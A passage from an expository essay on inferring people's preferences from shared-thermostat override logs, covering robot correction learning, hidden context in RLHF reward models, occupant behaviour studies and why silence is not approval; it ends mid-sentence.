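
Estimating everything at once is too slow during a task, so the robot uses a shortcut based on effort. It computes the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things it models. If the actual push was much harder, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot then scales what it learns by the probability that its model explains the push.

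In a test with 12 people, the method significantly reduced errors when participants corrected something outside the robot's model, and made no significant difference when they corrected something inside it. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

With Ana and Ben, the result depends on whether the learner tries to explain each override separately or all of them together. Each of the 16 overrides makes sense on its own, because someone with an ideal of 20 °C would change the temperature to 20 °C, and someone with an ideal of 23 °C would change it to 23 °C. Choosing a temperature is also the most direct way of getting it, so the learner detects no wasted effort. If it explains each override separately, its confidence therefore stays high throughout, it discounts nothing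 and the average is still 20.75 °C. Bobu and colleagues recognised this limitation in general terms, noting that each input might fit some hypothesis even though no single hypothesis fits them all.

If the learner instead looks for one ideal temperature to explain the whole log, the best-fitting β is 1 / (2 × 1.30²), or about 0.30. Settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C around one ideal would give a β of 2. The low value is a sign that one steady preference does not explain these overrides. But β would be just as low for one person who likes a warm house after a bath, so it doesn't show that there are two people.

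Discounting overrides that don't fit the current estimate is worse. Suppose the learner starts at 20.75 °C and believes that genuine overrides have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C around the ideal, while inexplicable ones could land anywhere in a ten-degree range. If it considers the two kinds equally likely beforehand, it gives each of Ana's overrides a 72% chance of being genuine and each of Ben's about 0.03%. Recalculating the average with those weights gives 20.0 °C, which is Ana's ideal, because the learner treats all of Ben's overrides as noise. If Ben had made the 12 overrides and Ana the 4, the learner would have settled on Ben's ideal and treated Ana's overrides as noise.

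Situational confidence helps if the learner stops and asks when it is low, and does harm if the learner only uses it to filter data. Bobu and colleagues suggest both uses, for different settings. Ignoring odd inputs is reasonable when a robot has one user who sometimes makes mistakes, but in a shared home those inputs may be the only ones a person ever made.

Knowing who made each override would not by itself solve this. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) presents a method that learns a reward function from many people's comparisons while estimating each person's reliability. This makes sense for detecting careless workers who are all supposed to be judging the same thing. If a learner used this approach to fit a single reward function to both Ana and Ben, it would probably rate Ben as unreliable.

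### The same result in language models

Chatbot developers face a larger version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two responses, over many pairs. A program fits a single reward function to their choices, usually with the comparison formula above, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The data often come from many annotators, but the reward function does not depend on which annotator made which choice.

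Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the learned reward function. Examples include the annotator's identity, their instructions or even the day of the week. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward function ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to another option.

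Suppose three quarters of the comparisons come from Ana and a quarter from Ben, and the options are 20, 21.5 and 23 °C. Ana always prefers the cooler of two settings and Ben the warmer. Then 20 °C wins 75% of its comparisons, 21.5 °C wins 50% and 23 °C wins 25%, so 20 °C scores highest. The scores would be the same even if Ana could barely feel the difference between 20 and 21.5 °C while Ben could not sleep at 20 °C.

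In a more serious example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on university admissions. It asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the advice for the majority but greatly harms the students who need the money.

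No algorithm can fix this in general from the pooled comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that different sets of people can produce identical comparison data while differing in which option has the highest average utility. Pooling does rank the options correctly by average utility in the special case where the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option independently. That may describe annotators who are slightly careless, but it doesn't describe Ana and Ben, whose preferences depend on the temperature in opposite ways.

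*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can also pass over an option that would win a majority against every alternative. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but if a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins with seven points to A's six. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that the match with Borda is exact only with unlimited data and a reward function flexible enough to fit anything. Real systems have few comparisons for each prompt and have to generalise, so it is harder to determine which rule they apply. The result also holds outside language models, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies it to comparisons between sequences of a machine's behaviour.

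A developer collecting annotation data can decide how many comparisons each annotator makes, and theoretical work such as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* often gives every annotator equal weight. In a household log, nobody sets how many overrides Ana and Ben each make, so their weights depend on their own behaviour. This gives them a reason to override more often or more extremely than they otherwise would.

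Developers can at least test for hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues had the program learn a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single number, and measured what share of the total variation came from differences between responses. They used a data set in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two together. Like a low β, the drop is a sign that something is missing, which people then have to identify.

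Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to recover the users' separate preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the hidden mix of annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A thermostat log contains slightly more information than pairwise choices because a person chooses from the whole dial. The 16 overrides form two clusters, at 20 and 23 °C. These are obvious in a chart but disappear when the learner reduces each override to a vote for cooler or warmer.

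*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time annotators take to decide as a sign of how strongly they feel. Under its model, this is enough to estimate the population's average preference without identifying the annotators. The nearest equivalent for a thermostat is how quickly someone overrides a setting they dislike, but that delay also depends on when they get home.

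Other methods need to know who made each choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one that represents each annotator as a mixture of a few basic reward functions and can fit a new person from very few comparisons. Data that identify the annotator are scarce even in AI research, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compared crowdworkers with experts on the same items. The two groups often disagreed about individual responses, but their averages ranked six chatbots in exactly the same order, so someone who saw only the ranking would have concluded that the groups wanted the same thing.

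## Separating preference from presence, tolerance and misunderstanding

People usually override a thermostat only when they are at home, and even then they often put up with a setting they dislike. Suppose someone adds names to the log, and it turns out that Ana made the 12 overrides to 20 °C and Ben made the 4 to 23 °C. These counts don't show that the temperature matters three times as much to Ana. An auditor, someone who checks what a log can support before a learner uses it, has to allow for both absence and tolerance.

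### Presence and the probability of acting

Divide each day into a morning and an evening, which gives 28 periods in the fortnight, and assume that nobody makes more than one override per period. Then, for each person,

overrides = uncomfortable periods at home × probability of acting

A period is uncomfortable for a person when they are at home and the setting is outside their comfort band. The probability of acting is the share of those periods in which the person changes the setting. The scheduled 21.5 °C is outside both Ana's and Ben's bands, so every period at home starts out uncomfortable for each of them.

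| | Uncomfortable periods at home | Probability of acting | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 | 1 in 2 | 12 |
| Ben, if he is often out | 8 | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| Ben, if he is often at home | 24 | 1 in 6 | 4 |

Both versions of Ben produce the same log. If he is often out, he and Ana respond to discomfort in the same way, and the 3 to 1 ratio comes entirely from her being at home more. If he is often at home, he has as many chances to act as she does but acts a third as often.

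The number of overrides barely distinguishes the two versions. If Ben decides independently in each period, the chance of exactly four overrides is about 27% when he is often out and 21% when he is often at home. A longer log of the same kind hardly helps, because the average is four overrides a fortnight in both versions. There are also versions in between, such as one where Ben is at home for 12 periods and has a one in three chance of overriding in each.

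If Ben is often out, the log gives no reason to think he minds the temperature less than Ana does. Even if he is often at home, his one in six is not a measure of how much he minds. He may have a warm jumper, or expect Ana to turn the heating back down. He may also use something other than the thermostat. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, sent short surveys to people's phones, some just after a thermostat change and others at random times. Reports of using a secondary heater came only from the random surveys, as we would expect if people use either the heater or the thermostat, although the abstract describes the difference as not significant. (A probability of acting close to zero is harder still to interpret, and the next section deals with it.)

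The width of the comfort band affects the other half of the formula. Suppose Ben's band extended 1.5 °C on either side of his ideal instead of 1 °C. The scheduled 21.5 °C would then be just inside it, and he would have a reason to override only after Ana turned the thermostat down to 20 °C. How many uncomfortable periods he had would therefore depend on how often she did that. So in a shared home, an auditor can't count one person's uncomfortable periods without knowing what the other person did.

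### What would separate the two cases

The most useful addition to the log is a record of who was at home in each period, including the periods when nobody touched the thermostat. This record would show whether Ben overrode the thermostat 4 times in 8 periods at home or 4 times in 24.

Two weeks is still too short for a precise answer. With 4 overrides in 8 periods, the 95% range for the probability of acting is 16% to 84%, and with 4 in 24 it is 5% to 37%. After twenty weeks at the same rates, the ranges would narrow to about 39% to 61% and 12% to 22%, and would no longer overlap.

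Some thermostats, such as Ecobee's, already collect part of this with motion sensors. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) used sensor readings from 27,764 thermostats to estimate when people were at home. The sensors were rarely wrong when they detected someone, but they detected people only about a third of the time they were home, since a person reading on the sofa barely moves. An auditor using the raw readings would therefore count only about a third of the hours people spent at home, and the rate of overrides per hour would look about three times its true value. Kane and Sharma treated gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections as time at home, but they had no independent record of presence to check this choice against. Motion sensors also don't identify who set them off, so phone locations or a simple diary would be better for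 Ana and Ben.

Knowing that Ben was home doesn't show that he was cold. Pathak and colleagues used random surveys, which help because they sample moments when people did nothing. All the adults in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado could take part. Each survey took under ten seconds and asked whether the person wanted to be warmer or cooler, how strongly, and what they had done in the past hour that might affect their comfort. The researchers sent at most eight a week, none late at night and none within 15 minutes of someone arriving home. If Ben kept reporting that he was cold when he left the thermostat alone, an auditor would know that comfort did not explain his low count.

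A change of routine can serve the same purpose. If Ben started working from home and his overrides rose from 4 a fortnight to about 12, his earlier absence would probably explain the original gap.

### Other reasons for an override

Presence and tolerance are the largest of several factors that can change the number or size of overrides while a person's ideal stays the same.

| Cause | How it may show in the log | What would help to check it |
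|---|---|---|
| Hours at home | Overrides cluster at times when one person is in | A record of who was at home |
| Width of the comfort band | Small departures go uncorrected and large ones do not | Comfort ratings at several temperatures |
| Access to the wall unit or app | Most changes come from one device, some while the house is empty | Which device made each change, and who can use it |
| Who pays | Changes mostly save energy, perhaps more so after a bill | Who pays, and when bills arrive |
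| Guests | A run of unusual settings that stops abruptly | Dates of visits |
| Weather | Changes follow the outdoor temperature | Local weather records |
| Default hold length | The same setting recurs at fixed intervals | The thermostat's hold setting |
| Habit | Changes come at the same time each day, whatever the temperature | Indoor temperature before each change |
| Distrust of automation | Changes come just after an automatic one, or just before it | The schedule and any automatic events |
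| Mistaken beliefs about the machine | An extreme setting, then a return to a moderate one | How the person thinks the heating works |

People's own explanations confirm that several of these matter. Pathak and colleagues received 220 written reasons for actions that affected comfort and sorted them into categories that could overlap. The person's own thermal discomfort appeared in 118, outdoor conditions in 36, another person in 19 and routine in 18. Answers about another person included "Wife" and "Others in the household would complain". The figures are only a rough guide to the reasons for thermostat overrides, because they also cover opening windows and changing clothes, and the households had volunteered.

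Only one of the 220 reasons mentioned money. That may understate its influence, since someone who always pays the gas bill might settle on 20 °C partly to save money but write "too hot" when asked about a particular change. The direction of a change is also weak evidence of a wish to save money. In Kane and Sharma's data, a little under 60% of manual changes increased energy use. The rest reduced it, but people also turn the heating down when they go to bed or leave for work.

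Overrides depend on how people access the thermostat. Someone without the app has to walk to the wall unit and may not bother for half a degree, while someone with the app can change the temperature without feeling it. If Ben sets 23 °C from the train, his override is evidence of the temperature he wants to come home to, but not evidence that he found the room too cold.

A count of overrides also ignores how long each one lasted. On an ecobee thermostat, a manual change can last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change or indefinitely. Suppose Ana's 12 overrides lasted two hours each and Ben's 4 lasted six hours each. Each would have had their chosen setting for 24 hours in the fortnight. An auditor should compare the hours at each setting as well as the number of overrides.

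People who distrust automation may override it before it makes the change they object to. In demand response programmes, an electricity utility adjusts people's thermostats for a few hours to reduce peak demand. Kane and Sharma note that some people may turn up the heating before an adjustment they expect. A learner that compares each override with the setting immediately before it would then wrongly infer that the person disliked a temperature they were content with.

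In *Exploring smart thermostat users' schedule override behaviors and the energy consequences*, Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner (2020) found overrides too varied and too sparse to link each household's to a few recognisable conditions, as Huchuk explained in the ASHRAE interview mentioned earlier. An auditor therefore can't use such conditions to sort a household's overrides by cause. Some simple assumptions about the typical user were also wrong. For instance, only a small group kept the thermostat continuously overridden and never changed the setpoint.

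So an auditor can't use the 16 overrides from Ana and Ben's home to estimate the effects of ten causes separately. Data from thousands of homes can show how much a cold day raises the number of overrides on average, but not whether the cold explains Ben's four overrides. Huchuk also suggested repeating the analysis on another manufacturer's thermostats, with different default holds. Until then, it is hard to know how much of the pattern comes from the users and how much from the default.

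### How long people wait

A learner could try to infer how strongly a person objected to a setting from the delay before they overrode it. Kane and Sharma's study is the best large source on this delay. Most of its analysis is based on 1,410 homes whose owners reported a single occupant, because separating the behaviour of several people would have been more complex. This also makes the study a useful baseline, since the occupants of these homes have nobody except guests to disagree with.

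They measured the time between each override and the previous change of setting, whether made by the schedule or the person. They kept only cases where someone seemed to have been at home throughout, for up to two hours. The median wait was 28 minutes for overrides of 2 °F (1.1 °C) and 15 minutes for overrides of 8 °F (4.4 °C), for both heating and cooling. Sharma's doctoral thesis, *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications* (2025), which extends the work, rounds these to 30 and 15 minutes. The curves fitted to the data fall by 7 or 8% for each additional degree Fahrenheit of override.

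The size in these figures is that of the person's own correction, so they don't directly show that people react faster when a schedule or a utility imposes a larger change. Kane and Sharma call this size the "degree of discomfort", assuming that people move straight to a comfortable temperature. Sharma's thesis renames it the "degree of override", which is more accurate.

The medians also cover only overrides that happened. Kane and Sharma conclude that half of *occupants* correct a 2 °F discomfort within about 30 minutes, but the data show only that half of the *overrides* of that size came within that time. The figures leave out anyone who sat through the same discomfort without acting. The medians therefore measure how quickly people act when they do act, and can't tell us how likely Ana or Ben is to act.

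The delay is also not very informative about a single override. The heating curve gives a median wait of about 29 minutes if Ben raises the scheduled 21.5 °C to 23 °C, and about 23 minutes if he raises Ana's 20 °C to 23 °C. According to Sharma's thesis, predictions from this curve had a typical error of 55 minutes, so the six-minute difference is far too small to show which setting he was reacting to.

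The number of overrides depends on how long people are exposed to a setting as well as on its size. In a Massachusetts demand response pilot that Kane and Sharma cite, up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, and 10% did so for a three-hour event, or between 3 and 4% per hour in both cases. Most of the difference between the totals could therefore come from participants having more hours in which to act during the longer event, rather than from their objecting to it more strongly.

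When Kane and Sharma repeated the analysis on all the homes, the medians for heating rose only to 30 and 17 minutes. They concluded that social factors have little effect on these dynamics. The comparison is a weak test because the larger group included the single-occupant homes and others that had not reported their number of occupants. Two people who keep undoing each other's settings could also produce much the same delays as one person who keeps adjusting. Even in the single-occupant homes, more than half of overrides changed a setting that the user had chosen by hand. Consecutive manual changes therefore do not show that two people are involved, which matters when working out who made each override.

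Sharma went on to compare three explanations of when people act. In one, they act after a fixed delay. In another, they act as soon as the room leaves their comfort zone. In the third, which Sharma calls thermal frustration theory, discomfort builds up until it passes a threshold. In slightly simplified form, the frustration F at each reading is

F now = α × F before + gap

where the gap is the distance between the room temperature and the person's comfortable temperature, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier frustration that carries over. When the person leaves, F returns to zero.

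In the frustration model, a person's probability of acting can depend on what someone else has done. Suppose readings come every five minutes, α is 0.9 (Sharma's estimates for real homes were mostly between 0.9 and 1) and Ben acts when F passes 20. With the room at 21.5 °C, the gap is 1.5 and his frustration levels off at 1.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 15. He is mildly uncomfortable all evening but never touches the thermostat. If the room then drops to Ana's 20 °C, the gap becomes 3 and his frustration climbs towards 30. It passes 20 at the fourth reading, 20 minutes later, and he turns up the heating. In the log, this looks the same as the wider comfort band described earlier. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to ask Ben whether he was cold at 21.5 °C.

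None of the three theories predicted real overrides well. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, all of them scored about 0.1 across 634 thermostats, even after Sharma removed overrides that were probably habitual. Sharma favours the frustration theory because it did best on another measure, the area under the curve, where it scored 49.4. That appears to be a percentage, in which case guessing would score 50. The theory reasonably describes how people might behave, but a learner shouldn't rely on it to explain a particular override.

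Sharma's simulations are more useful as a warning that habits can distort the estimate of α. The simulated occupant had an α of 0.9 and overrode the thermostat both from frustration and out of routine. Using all the overrides, the program estimated α as 0.4, as if the occupant quickly forgot any discomfort. Sharma then removed overrides that seemed routine based on the time of day, and the best estimates rose to 0.75 and 0.85. In a test where the causes were known, this filter found only 170 of the 769 routine overrides, so most of them stayed in the data. The true causes are unknown in a real log, so this kind of error could easily go unnoticed.

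### Mistaken beliefs about the machine

All of these calculations assume that people know what the thermostat will do with the number they choose, but many don't. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan and found two main beliefs, which he called the feedback theory and the valve theory. In the feedback theory, which is simplified but essentially correct, the thermostat switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the chosen temperature. In the valve theory, a higher setting makes the heat come out faster, as with a tap or an accelerator pedal.

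Someone who holds the valve theory may choose an extreme setting to warm the house quickly. One of Kempton's interviewees, Bill, described turning the thermostat up high when he was cold and then turning it down after a while. Kempton estimated from the interviews and two other small studies that 25% to 50% of Americans believed at least part of the valve theory. The estimate is old and rough. In one of the studies, of 43 students, the share who would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

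If Ben is one of these people, the learner can go badly wrong. Suppose that each time he wants 23 °C, he first sets 27 °C to hurry the heating along and turns it down to 23 °C once the room is warm. The log now has four extra overrides, and the pooled average rises from 20.75 °C to

(12 × 20 + 4 × 23 + 4 × 27) / 20 = 22.0 °C

which is at the bottom of Ben's comfort band and a degree above the top of Ana's. His ideal is still 23 °C and hers is still 20 °C. His mistake about furnaces has given him more influence over the thermostat than he would have had if he understood it. The Nest patent's rule for grouping entries made close together would correct this, but only if he turned the dial back quickly enough.

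Some extreme settings are sensible, though. Kempton points out that someone who comes into a cold house may still feel cold when the air reaches the right temperature, because the walls and furniture haven't warmed up yet. A higher setting for the first half hour can be more comfortable. In some houses, the rooms furthest from the heating get colder in cold weather, so turning up the thermostat can make sense.

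A mistaken belief can even make a person's overrides suggest the opposite of what they want. One of Kempton's interviewees wanted to turn the heating down at night to save fuel. Her husband argued that reheating the house in the morning would use more than they saved, which Kempton describes as an error. If he acted on that belief, he would keep the heating on all night to save fuel, and a learner would infer that he liked warm nights or did not care about the bill.

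Frequent changes can also come from either one person's belief in the valve theory or a conflict between occupants. Kempton examined automatic records from townhouses in New Jersey, and in one of them someone had changed the thermostat at least hourly whenever anybody seemed to be awake. Over two years, the settings ranged from 61 to 85 °F (16 to 29 °C). Kempton attributed this to the valve theory but could not interview the household, and conceded in a footnote that the cause might have been "domestic conflict over desirable setting". This ambiguity was smaller for Kane and Sharma in single-occupant homes, where about 20% of users made more than one further override in a row. Kane and Sharma took this as a sign of valve theory, but in a shared home the same run of changes could easily come from a disagreement between occupants.

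Kempton's evidence comes from interviews and from logs of different households, so it doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the behaviour. A recent experiment changed people's beliefs directly, though on a much more artificial task. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University, to help an animated elf plan a route to a cookie without falling off a cliff. Everyone had the same goal, but the researchers randomly told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The elf never carried out a plan, so participants couldn't discover the truth by watching.

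Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route near the edge, and then gave feedback in three games. In one they chose between two routes, in another they dragged points on a route to correct it, and in the third they placed obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan a new route. The researchers used the third game to represent an off switch, although an actual off switch would end the task. For each game, they measured how closely the feedback matched a cautious route that would be best on slippery ground.

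The instructions changed both participants' beliefs and their feedback. Being told that the ground was stable or slippery shifted the feedback by about one standard deviation. In separate analyses of the two backgrounds, the change in participants' danger ratings was linked to a little over half of this shift when the background was grassy and about a third when it was icy. The rest may include participants giving the feedback they thought was expected, which the researchers had tried to discourage by describing the ground and leaving the choice of route to participants. This split is less certain than the overall effect because the instructions were randomized and the danger ratings were not.

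Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. Whichever game it learned from, a learner that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable would have concluded that some participants liked long walks. The researchers infer that switching to another kind of feedback will not remove the problem. That seems right for thermostats too, since someone who thinks the dial works like a tap could misjudge a choice between two settings in an app as easily as a setting on the wall dial.

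The experiment suggests checking for a mistaken belief in a household by explaining how the thermostat works and seeing whether the extreme settings stop. If they stop, they probably did not reflect a preference. If they continue, the person may want them, or may not have believed the explanation. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to persuade a spouse that turning up the thermostat would not heat the house any faster.

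## Deciding what it means when nobody overrides

Ana and Ben's fortnight has 28 periods. Counting at most one override per person per period, they had 56 chances to change the thermostat and used 16. The learner has to interpret the other 40, and many methods count them as approval. Nest Labs took a lack of interaction as satisfaction with the temperature, and robotics researchers often make the same assumption about someone who leaves a robot alone.

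### Silence as approval

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues assume that a person supervising a self-driving model car has a private standard for what is good enough. While the car meets it, the supervisor leaves the controls alone, even if they would have driven differently. As soon as the car falls short, they take over and steer it back. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) is a longer account of the method by the same group.

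If people behave like this, the learner can label every moment of the drive. It gives each action a in situation s a cost Q(s, a), and looks for costs that fit the labels as closely as possible:

| What the supervisor did | What the learner infers |
|---|---|
| Left the car alone | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Took over shortly afterwards | Q(s, a) > B |
| Chose action a while in control | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

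B separates good enough from bad. In the experiments, "shortly afterwards" meant that the takeover came within 15 steps, or about three metres of driving.

The top row was valuable. The car needed 311 steps of human control before it consistently avoided collisions on a sharp right turn. A rival method that learned only from the supervisor's corrections needed 223, but its car weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. Its data came mostly from emergency recoveries and contained little ordinary good driving.

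For a thermostat, the cost could be the squared distance from a person's ideal, with B set to 1 to match a comfort band of 1 °C either side. The method would then place the ideal of anyone who leaves the thermostat at 20 °C between 19 and 21 °C. That is correct for Ana but wrong by at least two degrees for Ben. The method isn't reliable even for Ana, who overrides the scheduled 21.5 °C in only 12 of her 24 periods at home. It would label the temperature in the other 12 periods as good enough, although 21.5 °C is outside her comfort band.

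These experiments used one human supervisor, whom the researchers told to intervene as consistently as possible. Spencer and colleagues left trust, cooperation and differences between supervisors to future work. They did vary the supervisor's behaviour in simulation, and found that the car learned little from a supervisor who almost never intervened. When the supervisor judged similar situations inconsistently, the car's performance stopped improving at a lower level.

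### What the approval reading assumes

Not overriding a thermostat shows approval only if the person was present, noticed the temperature, could change it and felt free to. A robot's supervisor usually meets the equivalent conditions, but someone who shares a thermostat may not.

If Ben is often out and is at home for only 8 of the 28 periods, he was absent for 20 of the 24 periods in which he was silent. People can also leave a room because of its temperature. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 46 parents and children from 21 Taiwanese families about energy use. One mother, Angela, kept the air conditioning at 27 °C to save energy. She thought her children might still feel hot, because they went to their father's room, which he kept at around 22 °C. A learner controlling Angela's air conditioner would receive no override and might conclude that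 27 °C suited everyone.

People may also be present without noticing the temperature. They don't watch a thermostat the way a supervisor watches a robot, and they can't override it while they're asleep. Another mother in the study, Samantha, checked her children at bedtime and raised the setting to about 26 °C if they were tightly wrapped in their blankets. If she hadn't checked, the log would have shown a cold night with no overrides.

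Not everyone can use the controls, either. In one of the Taiwanese families, the others relied on schedules, but the visiting grandmother was unused to the smart devices and worked the air conditioner by its physical switches. She could turn it off but could not easily object to the schedule.

Such differences are common in homes with smart devices. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) call the people who introduce new functions to a smart home pilot users and those who live with the result passenger users. From one-hour interviews and a survey of paid online workers on Mechanical Turk, they concluded that this split is common in households with several users. They also found that smart homes tend to reflect the pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living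 in Shared Home Environments* (2024) describes the relationship Koshy and colleagues found as a spectrum, in which pilots try to accommodate passengers but put their own needs first.

*You Just Assume It Is In There, I Guess* (2022) surveyed UK families about their connected devices. A single person managed the device in 633 of the 886 cases that respondents described in detail (71%), and in about 60% of those cases the arrangement was deliberate. These figures are only a rough guide, because the survey covered all kinds of connected device and others in the house may still be able to adjust a device that one person manages.

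### Evidence that people hold back

Whether people feel free to act is the hardest condition to check, because someone who holds back leaves no record. The Ohio diarists reported fewer thermostat changes on days with conflict, and other studies describe how people come to leave a control alone.

The clearest case in the Taiwanese study involves a family's water heater. Brandon capped it at 42 °C because he thought it wasteful to heat water further and then mix it with cold. His wife, Ashley, raised it to 50 °C in winter, and he turned it back down. Sometimes she discovered the water was too cold for her only after she had undressed. She told the interviewers that she eventually "gave in" and got used to adjusting the temperature herself before each shower. The heater could then stay at 42 °C for most of the day without anyone objecting, and a learner that counted those hours as approval would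 greatly underestimate the temperature Ashley prefers.

People in shared offices show similar restraint. *Sharing lighting control in an open office* (Lashina, Chraibi and colleagues, 2019) describes two field experiments that gave people in open offices personal control of the lighting. Participants were self-conscious about the people around them and used various strategies to avoid conflict. They also minded losing the control more than they had enjoyed getting it, so someone who no longer uses a control may still care about it.

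Home cameras provide a more distant parallel. *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) cites earlier research in which some people worried about a camera in their home but felt uncomfortable confronting the person in charge of it.

*Culture, conformity, and carbon?* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey here. It covered 3,472 staff, researchers and graduate students in university offices in Brazil, Italy, Poland, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States, and asked what they did first when they felt too hot or too cold at work.

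| | Too hot | Too cold |
|---|---|---|
| Personal adjustment (clothes, drinks, moving, windows) | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| Technology (thermostat, personal fan or heater) | 30.4% | 21.4% |

So at most about a fifth of those who felt cold went to the thermostat first, and the real share must be lower because the figure includes people who switched on their own heaters. The rest wouldn't appear in a thermostat log, at least at first, although they had said they were cold. The survey doesn't show how many were content once they had put on a jumper.

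Access to controls accounts for some of this. People who could control a thermostat had 1.9 times the odds of choosing technology first when cold, and 1.7 times when hot. Sharing an office also seems to matter. People with an office to themselves had about 1.6 times the odds of choosing technology when cold, after allowing for which controls they had. The difference when hot was smaller and could have been chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who share an office cope in other ways because changing the controls might make others uncomfortable. They also report that women chose technology less often than men, but they describe their coding of gender in two opposite ways, so the direction is uncertain.

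People in the survey also rated how likely they would be to accept a temperature based on the majority of their co-workers' opinions. The average was 3.81 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Across all the shared controls, including windows and lights, willingness to conform was higher among people who thought their colleagues expected them to share. It was 0.18 points lower among people with their own office, and 0.09 points lower for each additional control a person could use.

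These are modest differences in what people said they would do, and the sample does not represent each country's office workers. Still, if people go along with a majority they disagree with, their not overriding the thermostat shows what the group accepts rather than what each of them finds comfortable. Colleagues' requests also accounted for about 20% of the use of office controls, so a person who never touches the thermostat may have a preference that was met by asking someone else to adjust it.

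### Silence as missing data

It is safer to treat silence as a missing answer about whether the temperature is all right. Missing answers cause the largest errors when they are missing for a reason related to what they would have been. Ben may leave the thermostat alone because he is comfortable, or because he is cold but expects an argument if he changes it.

Chen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Between 3.5% and 10.7% of the answers needed for their analysis of conformity were missing, and a test showed that the gaps were not completely random. They used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. This works when a participant's other answers are a good guide to the missing one. But Ben's only answers in the log are his overrides, which come from times when he was willing to act, so they may be a poor guide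 to what he wanted at other times.

A person who never acts can still leave some information. Suppose Ben is at home for 24 periods and makes no overrides at all. Let q be the share of those periods in which he is uncomfortable, and p the probability that he acts when he is. If the periods are independent,

P(no overrides) = (1 − pq)²⁴

This falls below 5% once pq exceeds about 0.12, so at the usual 95% level q can be at most 0.12 / p. The table shows this limit and the limit for a log ten times as long.

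| Probability of acting when uncomfortable | Most he could be uncomfortable, after 24 silent periods | After 240 silent periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 23% of periods | 2% of periods |
| 1 in 6 | 70% | 7% |
| 1 in 20 | No limit | 25% |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

If Ben reliably acts when he is uncomfortable, a long silence shows that he is seldom uncomfortable. But if his probability of acting might be zero, he could be uncomfortable every evening for years and leave the same empty log. A longer silence can't rule this out, so we need other evidence that he would have acted if he were uncomfortable.

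Spencer and colleagues in effect set p to 1, because their supervisor takes over as soon as the car stops being good enough. *RLIF* (2023), another method for learning from interventions, is less strict. Its simulated expert intervenes with a set probability when the robot's action is worse than their own by more than a certain margin. The paper acknowledges that real people may not behave this way, and includes a test with a human supervisor. A shared thermostat is harder to model because p can change, and one person's reactions can push another person's p to zero.

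### When Ben stops overriding

Suppose the log records who made each override, and Ana reversed all four of Ben's in the first fortnight. In the second fortnight, Ben makes no overrides. He is at home for eight periods, and each time Ana has already turned the heating down to 20 °C.

Before the second fortnight, the learner is 95% sure that Ben's ideal is 23 °C. It gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that his ideal is 20 °C and that something temporary explained his four overrides. He acted in half of his periods at home during the first fortnight, so the learner assumes that he still acts half the time when he is uncomfortable. If he wants 23 °C, the probability of eight silent periods in a row is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. If he wants 20 °C, silence is certain. The odds on 23 °C therefore fall from 19 to 1 to

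19 × 1/256 ≈ 0.07

which is a probability of about 7%. The learner's average estimate of Ben's ideal drops from 22.85 °C to 20.2 °C, although his ideal is still 23 °C. He has only stopped asking for it.

The learner can also allow for deference, the possibility that Ben has given up because Ana always turns the heating back down. If he has given up, he would be silent whether his ideal was 20 or 23 °C, so his silence leaves the odds at 19 to 1. If the learner assigns a 50% chance to his having given up, its confidence in 23 °C falls only to about 90%, and further silence will hardly reduce it. That 50% is an assumption, and the silent periods can't show whether it is right.

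Allowing for deference also has a drawback. People sometimes get used to a temperature, and if Ben had come to like 20 °C, this learner would be very slow to learn that.

Nor is it neutral to ignore silence altogether. If Ana makes another 12 overrides in the second fortnight, the average of all the overrides over the four weeks is

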